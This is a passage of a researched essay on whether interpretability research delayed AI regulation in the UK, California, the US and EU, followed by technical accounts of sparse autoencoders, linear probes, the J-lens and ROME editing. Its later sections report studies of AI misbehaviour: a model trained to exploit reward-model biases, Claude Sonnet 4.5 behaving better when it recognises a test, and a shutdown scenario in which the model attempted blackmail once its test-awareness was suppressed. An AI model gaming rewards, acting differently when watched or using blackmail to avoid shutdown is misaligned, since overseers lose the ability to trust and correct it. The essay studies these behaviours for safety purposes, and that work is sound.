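The UK offers a better test, because the lawmakers who received the firm's evidence published their assessment of it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions for its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

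The committee did not rely on the claim. It still described the models as "poorly understood" black boxes, and warned that this might make it extremely difficult for engineers to correct the fault if one failed inside the power or water supply. It also thought some improvement in interpretability was highly likely within three years, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved. The committee did cite Andreessen Horowitz on competition, regulatory capture and the argument that existential risk is a distraction. The firm may have had some influence through those arguments, although other witnesses also made them.

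OpenAI also made the "not ready" argument to the same committee, writing that science-based measurements of the risks from the most advanced systems were "still nascent". The argument was harder to dismiss because people with nothing to sell agreed. The government's chief scientific adviser told the committee that nobody yet had tests for AI that would match even the first stage of a drug trial. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, didn't think engineers could yet analyse language models the way they analyse aircraft software.

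The committee's conclusions reflect that argument only in part. It advised against extensive primary legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new, the uncertainties were too high and the risk of stifling innovation was too great. Yet it also asked the government to develop compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a product, and it called long-term reliance on voluntary agreements naïve. It evidently considered these positions compatible. To illustrate the danger of waiting, it pointed out that the seat belt was invented in 1885 but British drivers didn't have to wear one until 1983.

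The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents people in the creative industries, told the committee in a submission that models cannot easily unlearn data, and gave this as a reason for clearer rules. The committee later asked the data protection regulator to explain what redress people have once a company has trained a model on their information.

The government kept to principles that had no statutory force. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible, told the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected binding requirements eventually, but wanted to stay flexible for now. In September 2026 the government's published update on its AI work still listed no bill on the most advanced models. The evidence from Andreessen Horowitz cannot have produced this non-statutory approach, because the government adopted it in a white paper of March 2023, months before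 the firm first said that the problem was solved. The firm's statement could at most have helped to prolong the approach, and nothing the committee wrote suggests that it did.

### California's SB 1047

In California, the "not ready" argument changed a bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by very large models. According to a State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models that took at least $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training such a model and be able to shut down the models they controlled.

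In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly committee that would decide whether the bill advanced, and offered to support it if legislators amended it. The company mentioned its interpretability research as a credential, but it objected mainly to how the bill would be enforced. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body that would issue safety guidance, and allowed the state to penalise a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused.

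Anthropic later explained its reasoning to the governor, writing in August 2024 that prescriptive guidance backed by early penalties was too rigid "given the nascent state of AI technology". The argument has some force, because a company with a better idea than the official precautions may hesitate to try it. But the alternative is to penalize companies after a catastrophe, which is too late for the victims, and the company responsible may not have enough money to compensate them.

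Legislators amended the bill in mid-August, removing the proposed Division and substantially narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. Some of the Division's role passed to an existing agency. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains that this agency could set binding requirements for private auditors. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain and still had reservations about the auditing.

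Wiener's statement is nearly conclusive evidence that Anthropic's letter softened the bill. The letter preceded the amendments, the amendments resemble what Anthropic asked for, and Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged the connection. He did not say that he found the argument about immature science convincing. He needed votes, and most of the large companies were against him. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. He therefore had reason to make concessions that might win over a leading developer, even if he thought its reasons were poor.

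The case also fits the delay claim less well than it first appears to. Anthropic's complaint was about the state of AI technology and safety practice in general. It didn't promise Wicks a tool that would soon make the Division unnecessary, so the first of the delay claim's premises is missing. In August the company used the same point to argue for the bill. Very strict legislation might be premature, according to Campus Technology's summary of the letter, but a law that made companies write safety protocols, and tied those protocols to liability, would push them to invest in safety science. On this view, the science is immature partly because nobody is required to fund it.

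Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, who represents part of Silicon Valley, made a purer version of the "not ready" argument. In a letter published by the committee's Democrats, she told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The bill would have required companies to follow guidance that did not exist yet, and based their liability on it, even though developers had no standard evaluations to confirm that a system might cause critical harm. She supported regulation against demonstrable risks but thought this bill premature. Her examples of underdeveloped tools were standards, benchmarks and evaluations.

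Andreessen Horowitz had told two governments that AI models were no longer black boxes, but it opposed Wiener's major AI safety bill on other grounds. Its letter to him of 2 August opened by arguing that the bill would damage innovation, investment and American leadership in technology (a16z, 2024).

Both houses passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether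 a system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

Those are complaints that the bill regulated the wrong things. If Newsom meant them, they support a different law, possibly a broader one. But he also wrote of "a technology still in its infancy" and would not settle for a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This is the "not ready" argument applied to evidence about risk. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and announced he would work on guardrails with experts including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

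Newsom didn't mention interpretability or cite a promised tool as a reason to wait, so the veto doesn't support the narrow version of the delay claim. A broader version, that politicians invoked the immaturity of AI science to hold off a binding rule, passes its hoop test, because the governor used that argument and the bill died. It is unclear whether the argument moved him. Three of the largest technology companies lobbied against the bill, members of Congress from his own party urged a veto, and he plainly valued the industry. Any of these could have been enough to produce the veto.

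Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments from the industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said the developers of an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The veto therefore delayed binding rules in California by at least a year, and SB 53 relies far more on disclosure than SB 1047 did.

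### What Amodei asked governments to do

In April 2025, between the veto and the new law, Amodei published the essay opposing a compulsory scan and supporting a duty to disclose. He argues that disclosure would let companies learn from one another and show the public which of them were behaving responsibly. He had already suggested disclosure to the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. The rule was also convenient for Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability and would look good if every company had to report how it uses such research. Amodei says openly that he hopes to turn the research into a commercial advantage, and tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more themselves.

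His other request was for export controls on advanced chips, to keep China behind. He argues that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of that time to put interpretability on a firmer footing before going on to truly powerful AI. If China arrived at the same moment, he says, competition would make any slowdown impossible. Under this plan AI development would wait for interpretability, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that interpretability research delays regulation. The export controls would be binding and would affect chipmakers and Chinese competitors immediately, but the American slowdown would come later, and he doesn't propose a rule to require it.

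The dates in the essay also pose a problem for Amodei. He would bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years, although Anthropic is aiming for 2027. He also thinks AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. A law postponed until the scan is ready might therefore take effect years after the systems it was meant for appear. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

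Someone who believes all this could ask for a rule that makes developers bear the consequences of the missing science, for example by forbidding them to release the most capable models until somebody can inspect them properly. Amodei doesn't ask for one. The best defence of his position is that such a rule might amount to a ban of unknown length in one country while other countries carried on. Readers who doubt that China is close behind, or who favour a ban, will find this unpersuasive. Advances in interpretability would not settle that disagreement, which is about geopolitics and the size of the danger.

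The essay doesn't name any bill that would have required a scan, so it is hard to identify a rule that Amodei's argument could have postponed. What he did next offers some evidence about his motive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed this moratorium, though it would have suited an executive who cited young science to delay regulation. In the *New York Times* that June, he called it far too blunt because AI was changing too quickly to freeze the law for a decade. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

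If Amodei had wanted to delay rules in general, he should have welcomed the moratorium, or at least kept quiet, so the charge that he intended delay does badly on this hoop test. A cynic could make the narrower charge that he wants rules that suit Anthropic. In the same article, he asked for a federal disclosure standard and accepted that it could then replace state laws, which would have meant one light rule instead of several that might be heavier. But that charge would be one of regulatory capture, and it predicts that he would want a law soon.

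### Research money and deregulation in one plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which calls for both interpretability research and deregulation. The plan concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In another chapter, the administration tells federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding.

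The plan gives separate reasons for interpretability research and deregulation, so it doesn't support a critic's suspicion that the administration treated the research as a substitute for rules. The drafters want interpretability because the armed forces can't safely depend on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. They want deregulation because they think bureaucracy would smother a young industry that has to stay ahead of China. They don't argue that progress in reading models has made rules unnecessary, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with their admission that nobody understands the models well.

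The timing also counts against the critic's case. Trump asked for the plan in January 2025, in an order that Sherwood News reports also undid parts of Biden's policy. He had therefore chosen deregulation six months before the research programme appeared. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to sue states over AI laws that threatened American dominance, and warned that states that didn't comply could lose federal money. The administration's reasons, according to The Daily Upside, were the danger of a patchwork of state laws and competition with China.

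A simpler explanation of the pairing is that two groups asked for different things. Bau and his fellow researchers had requested money for interpretability, while Andreessen Horowitz wanted continued support for open-source models, which it said would promote competition and provide transparency. Both got something, and in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), the firm's partners celebrated a plan that put scientific progress and open source at the centre, after executive orders that they blamed for chilling innovation.

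Still, interpretability is unusually easy for politicians to like. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that policymakers and the public tend to assume it would be good, even as experts argue over its value. Dan Hendrycks is sceptical of the research but wanted the regulation; he runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. An administration that has ruled out most regulation can fund the research at little political risk, and may later benefit from having funded it. The delay claim would be much stronger if an official answered a call for a binding rule by pointing to the DARPA programme.

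### Europe's postponement

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, and the case is a useful comparison because the reasons are on record. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and moved the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026).

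The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to meet the law's requirements, several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce them, and companies lacked guidance. Businesses had also been pressing for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the EU's rules were unclear and overlapped.

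The official reasons for the delay did not include interpretability, but it could have contributed indirectly. The Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the people using them to interpret the output, and this requirement needs a standard. If work on that standard stalled because nobody knows how to explain a large model's decisions, immature science contributed to the delay. The drafters' minutes and drafts could show whether this happened. But the standards were late in general, including on risk management and record-keeping, which have little to do with reading a model's internals, and many systems for scoring loan applications are already simple enough to explain.

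A legislature accepted a "not ready" argument and postponed binding rules by more than a year, though nobody had promised an interpretability tool. This makes delays elsewhere weaker evidence of interpretability's influence, because ordinary administrative lateness and business pressure can evidently delay rules on their own.

The EU law as passed also sets fixed dates, which is better than what the Commission proposed. The proposal would have let the starting date depend partly on when the standards and other support became available, with a final deadline in case they didn't. With fixed dates, the committee writing the standards has a deadline to work to, and companies know when their duties begin. Lawmakers who decide to wait for an interpretability tool could likewise set a date on which developers must either use it or show by other means that their models are safe.

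## What has interpretability delivered, compared with what was promised?

A company that funded interpretability only as an excuse to delay regulation would have little reason to set itself a deadline, and even less to announce that a favourite method had disappointed, because it could keep promising a breakthrough. If a company keeps a promise, or openly admits that it missed one, that is some evidence that its research isn't a pretext. It isn't proof, because a cynical company can employ sincere scientists who get good results.

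### The 2027 goal

Most promises about interpretability are too vague to check, but Amodei gave one a date. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also felt the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and he bet that a dependable scan for even very advanced models would exist within five to ten years.

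The 2027 date hasn't arrived, and the wording will make it hard to say whether Anthropic has met it. "By 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last. Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with any model, so nobody can say whether a tool has found most of it, and Amodei didn't set a threshold for success. The nearest substitute for a complete list would be to plant known faults in several models, give the models to investigators who don't know what the faults are, and count how many they find and how many they report that don't exist. The faults would have to vary a good deal, because Amodei wants the scan to detect tendencies to lie or seek power as well as weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards.

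In October 2023, Anthropic forecast that the next main obstacle would be engineering rather than science. The study behind this forecast used a sparse autoencoder, and knowing how that method is trained makes it easier to understand why the forecast was wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large amount of text through a finished model, whose weights stay fixed, and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder turns h into the longer list of features, z, which has K entries, and then rebuilds h from it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the general form. In a common version, the two steps are:

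z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list, Wₑ and W_d are tables of adjustable weights, and bₑ and b_d are lists of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants, a little at a time and over a huge number of recorded lists, to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's column in W_d at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking their strengths and enlarging the columns.

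*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the hope that when only a few features can be active at once, each will correspond to a specific concept people can understand.

To see how the penalty works, suppose a model's activity at one layer consists of only two numbers, and an email complaining about a hospital produces (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features. For each unit of strength, "hospital" contributes (1, 0), "complaint" contributes (0, 1), and "complaint about a hospital" contributes (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by setting "hospital" to 3 and "complaint" to 4, or by setting "complaint about a hospital" alone to 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training leads the autoencoder to use the single feature. It will even set that feature to 4.95 rather than 5, because the error adds 0.0025 to the loss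 while the lower penalty removes 0.005.

The autoencoder has now learned a feature for "complaint about a hospital" because that represented the activity with the lowest loss. The model itself may represent hospitals and complaints separately and use them separately in later layers. The loss doesn't distinguish features the model uses from features that only summarize its activity compactly.

Researchers still need to test a name they have taken from the passages that activate the feature most. They can check whether the name predicts which new passages will activate the feature. They can also steer with the feature by adding its column to the model's activity. Adding two units of "complaint about a hospital" would change (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). If the model's answers to questions about the weather then include complaints about hospitals, this supports the name, because changing the supposed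 cause produced the expected effect.

Naming a unit in a model based only on the examples that activate it most can be misleading. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which the sentences that most activated a single unit shared a convincing pattern. With another collection of text, the pattern disappeared and the unit responded most to quite different sentences.

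Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to language models at about the same time as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a study that used computing resources donated to the non-profit EleutherAI. By 2024 Anthropic had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. This was an engineering success, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the extracted features covered at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

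Some of the entries may also be wrong. Nobody can check this directly on a real model, because nobody knows the true list of its concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen. Their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to separate into features than a language model's activity, so the figure can't be applied to Claude, but the result shows that the method can fail badly at the job it was designed for.

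### An audit with a planted fault

Amodei's best evidence that interpretability could find problems was an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this objective to investigate the model, and three identified it. The fourth could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

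Amodei says some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained strong clues, and they tested the model's behaviour from outside. The experiment is good evidence that auditors do better with more access. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading the model's internals.

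This is the closest thing to a test of the 2027 goal, but it covered only one fault in one model. The investigators also knew that something was wrong with the model, which an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know.

### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic put interpretability to more practical use when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's system card, a document describing the tests the company ran on it, reports that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested when given scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour. It might therefore have behaved well only because it was being tested.

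Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a long section on evidence from inside the model. Its researchers looked for changes in the model's internal activity during training. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model grew more aware of evaluations as training went on. The researchers then suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test and reran the scenarios.

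After the suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that misbehaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent of cases. Even so, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

Interpretability was useful here because the internal test showed that the model's score of zero, which had looked like evidence of good behaviour, depended partly on the model recognising an artificial situation. Outside testing could not easily have shown this. Anthropic also published a result that made its product look slightly worse, which someone who wanted the research only for reassurance would have been tempted to leave out.

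The company has continued to use such methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activity about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers gave its features names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", then estimated which features had most influenced a particular output. Like other feature names, these may suggest more than the evidence supports, especially "guilt".

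### Reading words that the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that doesn't need a catalogue of features. It converts the activity at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

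A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one list changes when somebody slightly changes each number in another. For a given layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity there would affect the activity at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

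Here ℓ is the layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. To read one moment in the model's processing, the lens multiplies the activity at that layer by J_ℓ and passes the result through the model's usual step for choosing words. A pattern of activity may lead to a word in one text by accident, so averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out patterns that generally make the model more likely to use that word.

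Changing the internal pattern for a word on the list can also change the model's answers. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. The lens had revealed a pattern that Claude used to answer questions about the language, but not everything that Claude used to write in it.

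The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words including "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

They then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none. In its written reasoning for the other 167 runs, it often appealed to ethics rather than to the artificial setting.

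Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models with planted faults. In a model trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens produced "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts. It produced "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. The results are encouraging for auditors, who often don't know what to look for.

The lens misses a lot, however. It can list only single entries from the model's vocabulary, so it has trouble with concepts that take several. The patterns it reads never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random patterns would explain. Anthropic says in its summary that the model doesn't need these patterns for most of what it does, such as using grammar or recalling simple facts. The researchers warn that misbehaviour a model had practised enough might bypass them too, so an empty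 reading doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Before publication, Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic's. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. He expects the lens to help auditors think of explanations for odd behaviour, but with many false positives, and he wouldn't be surprised if it contributed nothing to a given investigation. He adds that almost no interpretability method meets a higher standard.

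Nanda was less convinced by the blackmail result. Removing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word "fake", and what a model writes affects what it does next. So the researchers may have changed its behaviour by changing its vocabulary, without removing any recognition of the test. He still thinks there is probably some real effect, because without the intervention the model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

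### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

Nanda's caution followed negative results that his team published in March 2025 about sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would ever help with hard problems such as finding deception, it should already be able to do something that simpler methods couldn't.

The team chose to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The training examples included harmful requests that used known tricks to get around a model's safeguards, as well as requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding sentence contained. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with tricks the detectors hadn't seen.

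The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds the results, and reports harmful intent if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks.

A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on examples similar to its training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse on unfamiliar examples than a probe trained on the original activity, which means the autoencoder had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

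The autoencoder's one success was helping the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team then cleaned up the data, and because the linear probe benefited from this, the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

The results contradict Anthropic's forecast that engineering would be the main obstacle. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model contains a "true" set of human-readable concepts, and building a larger autoencoder doesn't answer that. They suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders and stopped prioritizing basic research on them, though they kept them as a tool.

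Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared autoencoder-based detectors with simple alternatives under difficult conditions and found that the autoencoders had no consistent advantage. The simple methods could also find faults in data. Two of the lead researchers said in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. By October 2026, enough such work existed for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), to consider separately whether the method recovers real features, whether people can interpret them and whether they are useful.

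Sparse autoencoders failed on this task, but linear probes, which also read a model's internals, succeeded. Smith and colleagues think companies could already use probes to monitor their models cheaply. A lawmaker would therefore be wrong to conclude from these results that no internal monitoring is ready.

In September 2025 Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious version of interpretability research was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He didn't expect researchers ever to understand enough to give robust guarantees, but he thought they had already made discoveries useful for safety.

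His team formally changed direction that winter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a measurable task connected to safety, try the simplest methods first, and invent new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns that a team following the plan may keep improving its score on a task long after the task has stopped having much to do with safety.

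DeepMind's interpretability team published its failure and moved its effort elsewhere, which fits poorly with the idea that interpretability research continues because it keeps regulators away. A cynic could fairly reply that DeepMind still has an interpretability team and that the team's candour is weak evidence about the motives of the executives who fund it, but the cynic would then need evidence about those executives.

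### Is the research worth the money?

Hendrycks and Hiscott were much more critical than DeepMind, writing in May 2025 that more than a decade of work and millions of dollars had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They gave examples going back to 2015. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model did one narrow task, but the resulting explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

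They think the failures have a common cause. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, but an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. Anything that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They suggest that if a short explanation could capture everything, engineers could have built a much smaller model.

This is a strong argument against trying to explain a model completely, but a weaker one against a tool that answers a single question. DeepMind's linear probe, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a model and still detects harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns across many units without first working out what each part does. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the steering of Sonnet 4.5 a few months later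 was closer to this approach than to a catalogue of features.

Potts published his reply to sceptics that August, without naming Hendrycks or Hiscott. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living cells, and he thinks a neural network should be easier to understand than a cell because people built it and can observe all of it. He also lists improvements that came from studying models' internals. For example, the discovery of circuits that continue repeated patterns in a text led to better designs for another type of model.

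Potts conceded, though, that he had no success story on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found the cause by looking at the model's internals. Potts wrote this before the Sonnet 4.5 system card appeared. The card would probably count as a modest success, since it improved Anthropic's understanding of a risk, but he was hoping for a case in which interpretability helps to catch or fix a serious problem.

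Interpretability researchers agree that much remains unsolved. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a model into splitting it into parts, working out what each part does, and checking whether the answer is right, and they describe open problems at each stage. One of these problems, also mentioned by DeepMind's team, is feature absorption. An autoencoder may have a feature for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "salmon" because a separate salmon feature already covers that word. For the same reason, an auditor monitoring a "deception" feature could miss a particular kind of deception and have no sign that she had missed it.

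### Has a release depended on any of this?

No company is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model's release because of an interpretability finding. Amodei expected internal scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. The system cards show a step towards that, since scans now inform the company's assessment before release. But Anthropic hasn't published a rule under which a particular internal finding would block a model's release.

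At least one safety claim did depend on interpretability research. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5 behaved as well as its predecessors even when it was less aware of being tested, and it had to suppress that awareness inside the model to show this. One commenter quoted in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* was reassured by good behaviour in tests that the model couldn't have distinguished from real use. Another replied that a model with bad intentions would misbehave only very rarely anyway. Outside readers couldn't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

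Outsiders can check more of the 2026 work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* reports that Anthropic released code for the J-lens and helped build a public demonstration on open models. Nanda's replication and the small example reproduced in Hugging Face's *J-Space* confirm that the method works on other models, but the blackmail figures for Claude still depend on Anthropic's own account. An outside auditor could check them under the secure-access arrangement that Bau and his co-authors proposed.

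## What happened when companies were asked to correct or delete what a model knows?

Editing and unlearning test the delay claim differently from interpretability because laws on correcting and deleting personal data are already in force. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to keep personal data accurate and, with some exceptions, to delete it when the person asks. The promise of a future tool can't postpone a duty that already exists, but a company could still offer a regulator that promise, or a cheaper measure, instead of complying. To tell whether any company did this, we need to know what the tools can do and what the companies said about them.

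### How to edit a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. They then ran each sentence again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject, here the Space Needle, so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They call this procedure causal tracing.

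Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer's activity at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect seemed to come from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each position in the text separately, rather than its attention module, which moves information between positions.

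Meng and colleagues then treated one table of weights in that module, W, as a store of keys and values. A key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the key by the table gives a value, Wk, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, an editor needs the subject's key, k\*, and a new value, v\*, that will lead the model to the new answer. The key is the module's average activity at the end of the subject's name, over 50 short random openings. To find the value, a program adjusts the module's output until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues the phrase "[subject] is a". The editor then replaces W with a new table:

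Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer already uses. Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the new table returns exactly v\* for the edited subject. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The change is therefore one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means.

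Suppose the lists contain only two numbers and the layer stores only two charities. The charity whose director has retired has the key (1, 0), and a similar charity has the key (1, 1). W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns (2, 0) for the first charity, which leads the model to name Ruth, the former director. It returns (2, 1) for the second. The value that leads the model to name Daniel, Ruth's successor, is (0, 3).

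C is the table of these two keys multiplied by its own transpose, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1) and Λ is (−2, 3). The edit adds a table with rows (−2, 2) and (3, −3) to the model's table, which then has rows (0, 2) and (3, −2). The new table returns (0, 3) for the first charity, so the model now names Daniel, and still returns (2, 1) for the second.

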